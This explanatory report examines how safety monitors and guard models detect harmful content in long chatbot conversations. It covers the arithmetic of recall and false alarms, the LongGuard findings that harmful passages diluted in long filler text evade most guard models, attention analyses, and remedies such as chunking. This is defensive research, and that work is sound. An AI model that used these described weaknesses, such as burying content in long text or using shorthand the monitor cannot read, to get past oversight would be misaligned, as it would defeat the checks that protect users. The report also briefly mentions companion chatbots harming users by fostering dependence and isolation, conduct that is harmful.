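# How well safety monitors catch harmful content in long chatbot conversations

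## What a conversation monitor does and what its recall means

A conversation monitor is a model that reads the dialogue between a person and a chatbot and flags harmful content. Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and to answer people in distress with care, but this training does not always work, so a monitor provides a second check. Some monitors are separate models, usually smaller and cheaper to run than the chatbot. In other cases, the chatbot's own model judges the conversation after writing its reply. Many monitors are guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Monitors look for content involving harms such as self-harm, threats of violence, child exploitation and weapons.

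Every monitor misses some harmful content. The usual measure of how much it catches is recall, the share of harmful items that it flags. Developers often measure recall on single messages, but a chatbot conversation can run to hundreds of turns (a turn is one message from either side). A recall figure for single messages cannot simply be applied to long conversations, partly for arithmetic reasons.

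### How a monitor reads a conversation

Typically, the user sends a message, and the operator's software passes it to the monitor, which returns a verdict. The chatbot then writes a reply, which the software also sends to the monitor. Both messages become part of the prefix (the conversation so far), and the process repeats with the user's next message.

Depending on its design, a monitor may receive only the last message, the last exchange (the user's message and the chatbot's reply), or the whole prefix at each call. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the input for Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters. The operator must leave out the chatbot's reply when the model checks a user's message, but must include the user's message when it checks a reply, because the reply may make little sense without it. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists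 the harm categories that apply. The template has room for earlier turns, but its closing instruction is to judge only the last message, so a monitor can receive a whole conversation and still judge one turn at a time.

Reading the whole prefix takes more computation but lets the monitor judge each message in context. Over 100 turns, a monitor that sees only the newest message reads 100 messages, while one that rereads everything at each turn reads 5,050, counting repeats, unless the software stores the earlier computation. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) chose the full prefix, so their monitor, built at the health company Sword Health, judges each user message in light of all the turns before it.

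*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a different setup in the mental health chatbot Ash, where the monitor reads the user's text but never the chatbot's replies. The paper reports one conversation in which a user explained a private shorthand for self-harm thoughts and later wrote only in that shorthand. The monitor did not flag the later messages. The chatbot, which had the explanation in its context, interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

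### What a flag can do

One common use of a flag is to direct a user to help. Claude.ai, the consumer site for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, has a self-harm monitor, which Anthropic describes as a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when a user might need support. When the monitor flags one, a banner points the user to a helpline, a text line or a chat with a trained person, depending on the country. Under Anthropic's published protocol, the monitor should also flag questions about how to help someone else in distress, and fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm. A banner shown to a novelist writing such fiction is therefore correct under the protocol, though the novelist may consider it a mistake.

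According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from "a separate detection system", not from Claude. The user can dismiss it, it doesn't affect the account, and it won't reappear for about two hours. Anthropic says it would rather show the banner needlessly than miss someone who could use it, which is reasonable when the user can dismiss a false alarm with a click. Anthropic also publishes percentages for how well Claude handles conversations about suicide, but those measure the chatbot's replies, not the recall of the monitor behind the banner.

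A monitor can block a message before the chatbot answers it, or stop a reply before the user reads it. In the Sword Health system, a confirmed flag adds instructions to the chatbot's prompt so that the next reply deals with the risk. Flags can also go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a check that Claude performs on its own conversation after each response. The check blocks nothing and feeds an offline review. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* describes a case in which Claude's safety systems flagged a user's entry and passed it to a human reviewer, who judged that it contained a credible threat and reported it to the police. The user now faces a criminal charge. Anthropic also uses flagged outputs to adjust its models' training and standing instructions.

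How many false alarms an operator can live with depends on which of these things a flag sets off.

### Recall, precision and the false alarm rate

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of a monitor called SHIELD. SHIELD is a general language model with written instructions to look for unhealthy emotional patterns, such as a chatbot encouraging dependence on itself. The test used exchanges of one user prompt and one reply. A researcher with clinical experience as a psychotherapist had labelled each exchange, and SHIELD was scored against these reference labels.

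| Reference label | SHIELD flagged | SHIELD did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 38 | 26 | 64 |
| Harmless | 22 | 411 | 433 |
| Total | 60 | 437 | 497 |

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags, here 38 of 64, or 59.4% (first row). With only 64 harmful exchanges, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 71%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor flags, here 22 of 433, or 5.1%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 94.9%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 38 of 60, or 63.3% (first column).

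Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful, which was about 13% in this test. Suppose the same monitor, with the same recall and false alarm rate, checked 10,000 exchanges of which 1% were harmful. It would flag about 59 of the 100 harmful exchanges and about 503 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so precision would drop to roughly one in ten.

The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless content the monitor checks. *PGuard* (2026) presents a family of guard models. In ordinary text traffic, they wrongly intercepted an average of 3.69% to 5.05% of users' queries, depending on the variant. On two test sets of harmless content designed to provoke false blocks, the average for queries ranged from about 6% to 15%. On traffic that mixed text with other media, the average was at most 0.6%.

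### Message, turn and conversation

Recall can also differ widely depending on whether a monitor is scored on isolated messages, on turns inside a conversation, or on whole conversations. Conversation-level recall is the share of harmful conversations in which the monitor raises at least one flag.

Areias and colleagues measured one system all three ways. Its recall was 0.88 on isolated, human-written posts and prompts from two public datasets. They then had language models play patients in simulated conversations with chatbots, about 14 turns long on average, and asked licensed psychologists to label the risk at each turn. In these conversations, the system's recall was 0.57 counted by turn and 0.92 counted by conversation. It falsely flagged 4% of harmless turns and 15% of harmless conversations.

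Recall by conversation and recall by turn measure different things, and neither is the single correct figure. A conversation counts as caught if the monitor flags it once, even if the monitor misses several harmful turns. Recall by turn also depends on how turns are labelled. Areias and colleagues counted a turn as harmful if any one of the psychologists had marked it, and the psychologists agreed less about which turns carried risk than about which conversations did. Some of the turns counted as missed were probably ones the psychologists disagreed about.

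Counting by conversation also hides delay, because a flag on the last turn counts as much as one at the onset, the first turn at which the conversation becomes harmful. In this study the median gap between the psychologists' first flag and the monitor's was zero turns, but the mean was 1.9, so in some conversations the monitor flagged the harm well after the psychologists did. That delay may be tolerable if the flag only triggers a help banner, but if the system is supposed to stop a reply, a late flag is close to a miss.

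### How errors add up over a conversation

The link between turns and conversations can be worked out if each error is independent of the others, as with repeated throws of a die. Let *r* be the probability that the monitor flags any given harmful turn. It misses that turn with probability 1 − *r*, and it misses all of *k* harmful turns with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*. The chance that it flags at least one of them is therefore

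1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*

If *r* is 50%, the monitor has a 50% chance of flagging a conversation with one harmful turn, an 87.5% chance with three, and a 97% chance with five. In the Sword Health study, turn-level recall was 0.57 and conversation-level recall was 0.92. Three harmful turns per conversation would be enough to produce that difference.

False alarms accumulate by the same rule. If *f* is the false alarm rate per turn, the chance of at least one false flag in a conversation of *n* harmless turns is

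1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

At an *f* of 1%, which sounds strict, the monitor wrongly flags 63% of harmless 100-turn conversations.

Breast cancer screening data provide a check on this arithmetic. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) analysed nearly three million screening examinations in the United States. An annual digital mammogram led to a false alarm 8.2% of the time, meaning that the clinic called a woman back but no cancer followed within the year. The formula predicts that 57.5% of women would have at least one false alarm in ten annual mammograms. The study estimated 56.3%, using a statistical model that allowed for age, breast density and other differences. Independence was a good approximation there, but it may be a worse one for conversations, because successive turns share a topic and a speaker, while successive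 mammograms are a year apart.

The two formulas also interact in a way that can make a monitor look better than it is, because a false flag on a harmless turn still counts as a flag on the conversation. Suppose a 100-turn conversation has one harmful turn, the monitor catches such turns half the time, and *f*, the chance of a false flag on each harmless turn, is 1%. The chance of at least one flag is about 81%, and most of the gain over 50% comes from flags on harmless turns. Even a monitor that never recognised a harmful turn would appear to catch 63% of such conversations. A conversation-level recall figure therefore means little without the false alarm rate for harmless conversations of similar length.

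### The false-alarm budget

Operators that block messages or send flags to human reviewers have to limit false alarms per conversation, because users lose patience when their conversations keep getting interrupted and reviewers have to open every flag. If an operator lets the monitor falsely flag at most 1% of harmless conversations, solving the second formula for *f* gives the highest false-alarm rate the monitor can have on each turn.

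| Harmless turns in the conversation | Conversations with a false flag if *f* is 1% | *f* needed to keep that share at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.002% |

To keep false flags to about 1% of harmless 100-turn conversations, a monitor can err on only about one harmless turn in 10,000. Published monitors err far more often. For ordinary text traffic, the lowest false-positive rates *PGuard* reports are 3.69% of queries and 2.32% of responses. At those rates, about 95% of harmless 100-turn conversations, split evenly between queries and responses, would contain a false flag if the errors were independent.

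Most monitors produce a score for each turn and flag the turn if its score is above a threshold set by the operator. Raising the threshold lowers *f*, but it also makes the monitor miss harmful turns whose scores were only moderately high. A comparison in *Safety-Flag* (2026) shows a similar tradeoff, although across different guard models rather than one model at different thresholds. ShieldGemma had a false alarm rate of 3.8% and missed 50.2% of harmful items. Llama Guard 3 had a false alarm rate of 4.8% and missed 34.5%, while WildGuard had a rate of 13.1% and missed 10.9%. A better model can improve on both measures, as WildGuard did compared with a fourth model, Aegis, but none of the four had a false alarm rate near 0.01%.

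*ExpGuard* (2026) measures recall at a fixed 1% false alarm rate, using test items from finance, medicine and law. At that rate, one version of Aegis caught 43.5% of harmful prompts and 34.0% of harmful responses. A false alarm rate of 1% per turn is still a hundred times too high for the 100-turn budget.

A rough calculation suggests how much recall might fall at lower values of *f*. Assume that the scores of harmless and harmful turns each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the monitor catches 43.5% of harmful turns at an *f* of 1%. It would then catch about 18% at 0.1%, the rate that a ten-turn conversation requires, and about 6% at 0.01%, the rate that a 100-turn conversation requires. This difference comes entirely from the budget, because the calculation assumes that the monitor separates harmful from harmless turns equally well in both conversations. Real scores need not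 follow bell curves, so these figures only indicate the size of the effect.

Whether recall falls with length then depends on how much harm the longer conversation contains. By the first formula, more harmful turns raise the chance of at least one flag. Ten harmful turns, each caught with a probability of 6%, give a 46% chance of at least one flag, compared with 18% for one harmful turn in a short conversation. The monitor is most likely to miss harm that is brief and occurs in a long conversation. Using one threshold for every conversation does not solve this, because a threshold strict enough for the long ones also lowers recall in the short ones.

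One way to soften the trade-off is to have a second model check the first one's flags. The Sword Health system uses a slower reasoning model for this, which cut the false alarm rate on one public dataset from 10% to 1.6% while recall fell only from 0.89 to 0.88. Even so, a rate of 1.6% per turn would put at least one false flag in about 80% of harmless 100-turn conversations. Another way is to make false alarms less disruptive. With the pause of about two hours on Claude.ai, a user sees only one banner even if the monitor raises several false flags in one sitting, so that monitor can use a much looser threshold than one that blocks.

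Fewer false flags are tolerable when people must review them. Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to audit Ash's conversations, judging each one four times. In a September sample of 10,000, clinicians reviewed all 276 conversations that the model had flagged at least once and the live monitor had not flagged. They found no suicide or self-harm risk in 231 of them, and there were more false flags than they could keep up with. For a December sample of the same size, the team required three flags out of four, which reduced the number of conversations to review to 68.

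### When the monitor does not read every turn equally well

So far we have assumed that the monitor detects harm as well at turn 90 as at turn 3. Real monitors may do worse at later turns. One possible cause is dilution, which means that the harmful passage becomes a smaller share of the text as harmless text builds up around it. Another is that the harm may not lie in any single message. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that the context that matters for safety can be spread across turns.

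The monitor's errors may also repeat. If it misses a message because of how a particular user talks about self-harm, it will probably miss the next one too, so further harmful turns add little to the chance of a flag. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of harmful turns in half of all harmful conversations and 10% in the other half. Its average recall per turn is 50%, and for conversations with five harmful turns, the first formula gives a 97% chance of a flag. The actual figure would be 70%, and nearly all the missed conversations would be in the half where the monitor catches only 10% of harmful turns.

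Repetition has the opposite effect on false alarms, because it concentrates them in fewer conversations. The Sword Health results are weak evidence of this. If turns were independent, a false alarm rate of 4% per turn over 14 turns would put a false flag in about 44% of harmless conversations, or 25% if only the user's half of the turns counted. The observed figure was 15%. It could also be lower because the harmless conversations were shorter than average, or because many false alarms fell on harmless turns in conversations that were harmful elsewhere. Still, the gap is a reason not to compute conversation-level figures from turn-level ones. The 0.01% target may be stricter than an operator needs, and actual recall may be lower than the first formula predicts. Settling either point requires a test on whole conversations.

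## Guard models tested on longer and longer text

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested whether guard models miss more harm in longer text by measuring recall at eight text lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768. Each text contained a short passage from one of 17 existing safety test sets, already labelled harmful or harmless, surrounded by enough harmless filler to reach the chosen length. At every length, each guard model judged 2,200 texts with a harmful passage and 1,600 without one.

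The researchers took filler from English Wikipedia and threw out any piece that at least one of several guard models flagged. They put the passage at the start of the text, at the end, or at one of three points in between. Each passage appeared once with random filler and once with filler on a related topic. Some passages were users' messages and others were chatbot replies.

### Recall at each length

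Average recall fell from 73.1% at 256 words to 23.0% at 32,768 words. The false alarm rate changed little, from 13.3% to 12.0%. The table gives both measures for seven of the models.

| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False alarm rate, 256 → 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 18.9% → 20.1% |
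| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 32.8% → 22.2% |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4% | 78.5% | 63.3% | 50.2% | 44.5% | 18.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 15.3% → 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 7.4% → 1.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% → 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16.3% → 43.1% |
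| Mean of all 15 rows in the study | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% | 13.3% → 12.0% |

The study's 15 rows cover 13 models. Two versions of Qwen3Guard can answer "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe, so each has a strict row, which treats that answer as unsafe, and a loose row, which treats it as safe. Chen and colleagues measure false alarms by safe recall, the share of harmless texts that a model labels safe. They report an average fall of 1.3 points in safe recall, but the figures in their table average to a rise of 1.3 points. They also describe the decline in recall as monotonic, although recall rises at the longest lengths in three rows. The largest of these rises was in NemotronGuardV2, from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768.

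More than half of the average loss occurred by 4,096 words. A conversation of 100 turns reaches that length if its messages average 41 words, and chatbot replies are often much longer. The problem is therefore not limited to the extreme lengths at the right of the table.

Scores on short texts poorly predicted scores on long ones. At 256 words, WildGuard had higher recall and a lower false alarm rate than gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, but at 32,768 words it flagged only 2 of the 2,200 harmful texts.

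Part of WildGuard's collapse came from badly formatted answers rather than a failure to recognise harm. At the longest length, 32,768 words, about 40% of its answers did not follow the required format. Chen and colleagues counted these as misses on harmful texts and false alarms on harmless ones. WildGuard is a version of Mistral-7B-v0.3. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives that model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, as 32,000 tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, so 32,768 words of English would overflow the window. However, WildGuard's recall had already dropped to 13.7% at 4,096 words, which fits easily.

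The model that held up best, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, works differently from most of the others. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the model reasons about how a developer's written policy applies before it classifies a message or a full chat. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that this can take a lot of time and computation. Reasoning can't fully explain the model's robustness, because GuardReasoner also reasons before answering and lost about half its recall. NemotronReasoning, which also explains its verdicts, fell from 77.2% to 14.6%. On this evidence, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B isn't ready to block messages in long chats, because it wrongly flagged about one in five harmless texts at both the shortest and longest lengths. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, since many of the harmless passages came from test sets that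 try to provoke false alarms.

### Dilution and length

Adding filler dilutes the harmful passage and also makes the text longer. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues built a control by repeating the harmful passage to fill the same length, so the text grew without diluting the harm. The averages below cover the 13 models, with Qwen3Guard in its strict setting.

| Text | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Change |
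|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| The harmful passage repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

Dilution cannot explain the 17.9 points lost in the control. If length causes the same loss when there is filler, dilution accounts for the remaining 33 points, about two-thirds of the total loss.

That subtraction is only approximate. The control contains many copies of the passage, including some at the start and end of the text, where models tend to detect harm best. A model that would miss a single passage in a long text could still detect one of the copies, so the control may understate how much length affects detection of a single passage. It could also overstate that effect, because thousands of words of repetition are unlike anything in a normal conversation and may make detection worse for that reason alone.

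Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) found independent evidence that the share of harmful text matters when length stays fixed. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, they gave three general-purpose language models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the hateful, offensive or toxic ones. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and between 5% and 50% of the sentences were harmful. At a given length, recall was higher when the share of harmful sentences was larger. In a separate test, recall fell when they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones constant. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the sentences were unrelated to one another, but the result matches the dilution account.

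Du and colleagues provide evidence that length alone also lowers performance. They gave models maths, coding and question-answering tasks and put filler between the information and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Performance dropped even when the filler was blank space or was masked so that the model could use only the relevant text. None of these tasks involved safety, but a similar weakness in guard models would help explain the losses in the repetition control.

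She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, reached a different conclusion about length. They gave five models 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with harmless Wikipedia documents. Adding five documents changed the verdict on about 11% of queries, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a miss. Adding just one document produced most of the effect, and going from one to ten changed few further verdicts. She and colleagues therefore doubted that the length of the text was the main cause.

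The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a count of changed verdicts includes both new misses and corrected misses. New misses rose from 55% of Llama Guard 4's changed verdicts with one added document to 95% with ten. Llama Guard 3's share rose less, from 50% to 75%. For those two models, more filler meant more missed harm. When the two gpt-oss models in the study judged queries, the number of documents made little difference, which is consistent with the strong results for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B in *LongGuard*. Ten documents is also a modest amount of text compared with 32,768 words.

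### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues then looked inside six of the guard models to find out why dilution lowers recall. A language model processes text with many small components called attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far, and these weights determine how much each one contributes to the next stage of the computation. The weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. The guard model forms its verdict at the last token of its input, so the researchers measured how much of the attention weight at that token went to the harmful passage.

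A simplified calculation shows how filler can win this competition. Suppose the passage has *m* tokens, the filler has *n*, and each passage token gets *w* times the weight of a filler token. Leaving aside the model's instructions, the passage's share of the attention is

*wm* / (*wm* + *n*)

When *w* is 100, the model strongly favours the passage. A 100-token passage then gets 98% of the attention in a 256-token text. In a 32,768-token text it gets 23%, because the small weights of the many filler tokens add up.

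In the six real models, attention on the passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the text grew 128-fold. It would have fallen much further if the models had stopped picking out the passage entirely. In the repetition control, attention on harmful text was higher at the longest length than at the shortest.

The margin is the model's score for answering "unsafe" minus its score for answering "safe". The model flags a text if the margin is above zero. On harmful texts with filler, the average margin shrank in all six models between the shortest and longest lengths. In several models, the margins for many texts fell below zero, so the model no longer flagged them. In the repetition control, the margins of most models stayed level or rose slightly.

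The study doesn't show how much recall an operator could recover by changing the threshold, because the researchers analysed margins only for harmful texts. In 11 of the study's 15 rows, false alarms fell along with recall, so those models had become more likely to answer "safe" whether or not the text was harmful. If the margins of harmful and harmless texts fall together, a lower threshold for long texts could recover many of the misses. If the margins of the two groups overlap more, lowering the threshold would mostly add false alarms.

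Chen and colleagues checked whether attention, margin and recall rise and fall together across 48 data points, one for each of the six models at each of the eight lengths. All three fall as text gets longer, so they would correlate even if they had no other connection. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure the association that remains after removing the trend with length. These were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall.

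Those correlations are weaker evidence than 48 independent points would provide, because the points come from only six models. Some of the association may reflect lasting differences between the models, if those that pay more attention to harmful passages also flag more of them at every length. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with their account, not as proof of cause.

An experiment that hid parts of the text from the models gives more direct evidence. With the full text visible, the six models caught an average of 47.8% of harmful texts of 8,192 words or more. When the researchers hid the filler and left only the harmful passage and the model's instructions visible, this rose to 70.2%. When they instead hid the passage and left an equal amount of random filler visible, it fell to 24.0%. Shortening the visible text therefore helped only when the harmful passage remained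 visible.

The models flagged almost a quarter of the texts even when the harmful passage was hidden. Unless the visible words carried some trace of the passage, these flags were false alarms that counted as hits, so the recall figures for long texts probably overstate how often the models recognised the harm.

The researchers also found that a small number of heads supplied much of the attention to the passage. In each model, the top 5% of heads supplied between 28% and 52% of it. They then used a related measure to select the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the passage over the filler. Multiplying these heads' attention to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Hiding the filler had raised recall by 22 points, so these heads account for only part of the problem.

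Some monitors don't depend on attention in this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that use the internal values a chatbot computes while it processes text. The probes had to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, both in short prompts and in prompts close to the limit of about a million tokens. One probe scored each token and averaged the scores. This is the simplest case of dilution, since every harmless token lowers the average. The probe missed 13.7% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99.1% in very long ones.

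A probe that used only the highest scores missed 15.3% of the short harmful requests and 0.4% of the long ones. Its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% on ordinary short prompts to 7.8% on very long harmless ones, because a longer text has more chances to contain one token with a misleadingly high score. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

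### Chunking and sharper attention

Chunked detection, the first of Chen and colleagues' two remedies for guard models, follows a similar principle. It cuts the text into equal pieces of 64 to 512 words and has the guard model judge each one separately. If the model flags any piece, the whole text counts as flagged. A harmful passage of 50 words makes up 0.15% of a 32,768-word text but about 20% of a 256-word chunk.

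The other remedy leaves the text whole and changes the selected heads. Each head computes a score for every token and converts the scores to weights with an exponential function. Dividing the scores by a number below 1 before this step widens the gaps between them. Dividing by 0.5, for example, squares the ratio between two weights. In the simplified calculation above, *w* would go from 100 to 10,000, and the passage's share of attention in the longest text would rise from 23% to 97%. The gain in a real guard model is much smaller because the method changes at most 10% of the heads. The method also requires access to the model's internals, whereas chunking works with any guard model operators can call.

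Chen and colleagues scored the remedies mainly by F1, which combines recall and precision and is low if either is low. At 32,768 words, the six models' F1 averaged 40.2% without a remedy, 56.2% with the best sharpening setting and 78.1% with the best chunk size. At 256 words, chunking was slightly worse than leaving the text whole, so the researchers also built a version that chooses the setting based on the text's length and whether it is a user's message or a reply. Across five test sets, this version raised the main score by an average of 21.8 points with chunking and 12.6 points with sharpening.

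The averages don't show the large differences between models. Chunking raised NemotronGuardV3's score by 40 points but didn't improve that of PolyGuard, which already handled long text fairly well.

Chunking raises the false alarm rate because false alarms accumulate over chunks much as they do over turns. With 64-word chunks, the six models wrongly flagged 21.8% of harmless texts at 256 words and 75.5% at 32,768 words, where each text requires 512 verdicts. Larger chunks produced fewer false alarms, but with 512-word chunks the rate at 32,768 words was still 34.9%. Across the main test set, the version that chooses its settings raised the false alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunking and to 21.9% with sharpening.

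False alarms may be more common in real conversations than these rates suggest. The researchers had removed any filler that a guard model flagged, so most of the chunks in this test were especially unlikely to cause a false alarm. F1 also makes the trade-off look better than it would be for most operators, because more than half of the texts in the main test set contained a harmful passage, a much higher share than in ordinary traffic.

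The remedies also need more computation. At 32,768 words, chunking processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single reading, and sharpening processed 1.8 times as many. In a live conversation, an operator could avoid most of the repeated work by storing the verdicts on earlier chunks and checking only the newest one. Fixes that need less computation seem to help less. When She and colleagues told guard models how to treat the added documents, or had them reason for longer, the verdicts became only slightly more stable.

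Chats can be split into chunks by message instead of by word count. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes an audit of the gaming platform Roblox in which researchers grouped chat messages into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines. Single messages would have been too short, because a message can be harmless in one exchange and part of grooming in another. Longer blocks would have been harder for people to review, and the language model might have overlooked messages in the middle. Harm that builds up over more than 50 lines may still not be apparent in any single block.

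### From encyclopedia text to conversation

A harmful passage may be easier or harder to spot in a conversation than in an encyclopedia article, so Chen and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia filler with real chatbot conversations from a public collection called WildChat. The average recall of the six guard models fell from 68.7% at 256 words to 44.0% at 2,048 and 27.3% at 32,768. With the Wikipedia filler, their average was 78.6% at the shortest length and 28.8% at the longest. Recall was lower with conversation than with computer code or Chinese text at every reported length.

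The decline therefore also occurs with filler other than Wikipedia text. The test with conversations used only about 50 harmful passages at each length, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Each harmful passage also came from a safety test set and was unrelated to the conversation around it. In a real conversation, the earlier turns often lead up to the harmful one and might make it easier to recognise. In the main experiment, filler on a related topic raised average recall by only 1.7 to 4.5 points, depending on length.

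Harm in real conversations may also be less obvious than the harm in these passages, most of which make sense without context. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that their models detected explicit abuse more reliably than implicit abuse. A veiled remark about self-harm in a long conversation could be harder to catch than a typical test passage of the same length.

A more serious objection is that *LongGuard* has the model judge a finished text once, whereas many monitors run at every turn. These monitors first process a harmful message when it is the newest one, at the end of the conversation so far. If guard models detect harm well at the end of a text, averages over all five positions overstate how bad the problem would be in practice.

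For users' messages, the results partly support this objection. Recall was higher at the start and end of the text than at the three positions between, and the gap grew from 6.7 percentage points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384. But the end position lost its advantage at 32,768 words, where recall for harmful passages at the end was 31.3%, down from 55.5% at 16,384. For chatbot replies, only the start had a clear advantage, and passages at the end did about as well as those in the middle. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that the end was the worst position, although their models had to list every harmful sentence instead of giving one verdict on the whole text.

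The format in which a monitor receives the conversation may matter as much as where the harmful passage appears. In the main experiment, the filler and the harmful passage formed one long message or one long reply. A conversation monitor usually receives separate turns with markers between them, and its instructions may tell it which turn to judge, as Llama Guard 4's do. Those markers could help the model find the newest message, but *LongGuard* did not test this. If a monitor reads only the latest exchange, earlier turns can't dilute the harmful content, but the monitor loses their context.

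A monitor that rereads the conversation from the start as it grows has more chances to catch a message it missed at first. Each chance is likely to be worse than the last, because the message is farther from the end of a longer text. The verdicts are also unlikely to be independent, because each reading covers almost the same text as the one before.

How much length matters depends heavily on the monitor. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11.4% of harmful requests in short prompts and 55.4% in very long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same instructions, missed 8.6% in short prompts and 6.1% in very long ones. The short and long prompts contained different requests, so Flash's small improvement may mean nothing, but its miss rate clearly did not rise as Flash-Lite's did. Studies of AI agents' transcripts in 2026 also found more misses at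 greater lengths, with large differences between monitors. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had seven models check agents' work for leaked data. Two of them lost up to 39 points of accuracy between 2 and 64 turns, while the other five stayed level or improved. Scores on short sessions did not predict which two would fail.

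## Two monitors built for companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, play the part of a friend, partner or confidant. The chatbot can harm users through that relationship, for example by making them feel guilty for spending time with other people. Such replies are less explicit than most passages in *LongGuard*, and general guard models often have no category for them. Two research teams have built monitors for this kind of harm. SHIELD is the prompted monitor whose error counts appeared in an earlier example, and CompanionGuard is a guard model trained on simulated conversations.

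### A supervisor tested one exchange at a time

SHIELD looks for five patterns in a chatbot's replies: encouraging over-attachment, crossing boundaries of consent, joining in roleplay of abuse or crime, manipulating the user into staying, and discouraging human relationships. In the main test, Llama 4 Scout followed SHIELD's instructions. After each exchange, the model returns either a marker for no intervention or a warning, which the user sees with the reply.

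To test it, Ben-Zion and colleagues used language models to write 100 prompts: 18 for each pattern and ten harmless technical questions. Some of the 90 pattern prompts explored emotional topics in a healthy way, and others were meant to draw out a bad reply. The researchers sent every prompt to five chatbots (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Kimi K2, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 1B). The team's clinician judged 10% to 16% of each chatbot's replies inappropriate.

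SHIELD's 59.4% recall is for all five chatbots combined. Its recall was highest for Gemma, the smallest chatbot, where it caught 11 of 14 inappropriate replies, compared with 8 of 16 for GPT-4.1. That difference could be due to chance, but more than half of SHIELD's false alarms were also on Gemma's replies, which is harder to explain by chance.

The team then varied the prompt and the model that followed it. The most detailed prompt defined each pattern, a shorter one gave keywords, and the shortest gave only the names of the five patterns.

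| Model acting as monitor | Prompt | Caught, of 64 | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Definitions | 38 | 59.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Keywords | 30 | 46.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Names only | 19 | 29.7% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Definitions | 32 | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Definitions | 29 | 45.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Definitions | 0 | 0% | 0% |

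(The paper misprints the specificity for the keyword prompt. The 3.2% here follows from its F1 score.)

Ben-Zion and colleagues present the prompts as a way to tune the monitor, since less detail meant fewer false alarms. But switching from definitions to bare names, the shortest prompt, lost 19 catches while removing only 11 false alarms. SHIELD flagged half as often, and precision stayed at 63.3%, so a flag was no more likely to be correct.

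Llama Guard 4 flagged nothing, although it had caught 55.5% of the short harmful texts in *LongGuard*. One likely reason is that it was trained on a fixed list of hazards that doesn't include emotional dependence. Another is that it was trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe", while SHIELD's instructions require a different kind of answer. Either way, its recall on general safety data did not predict how well it would catch this kind of harm.

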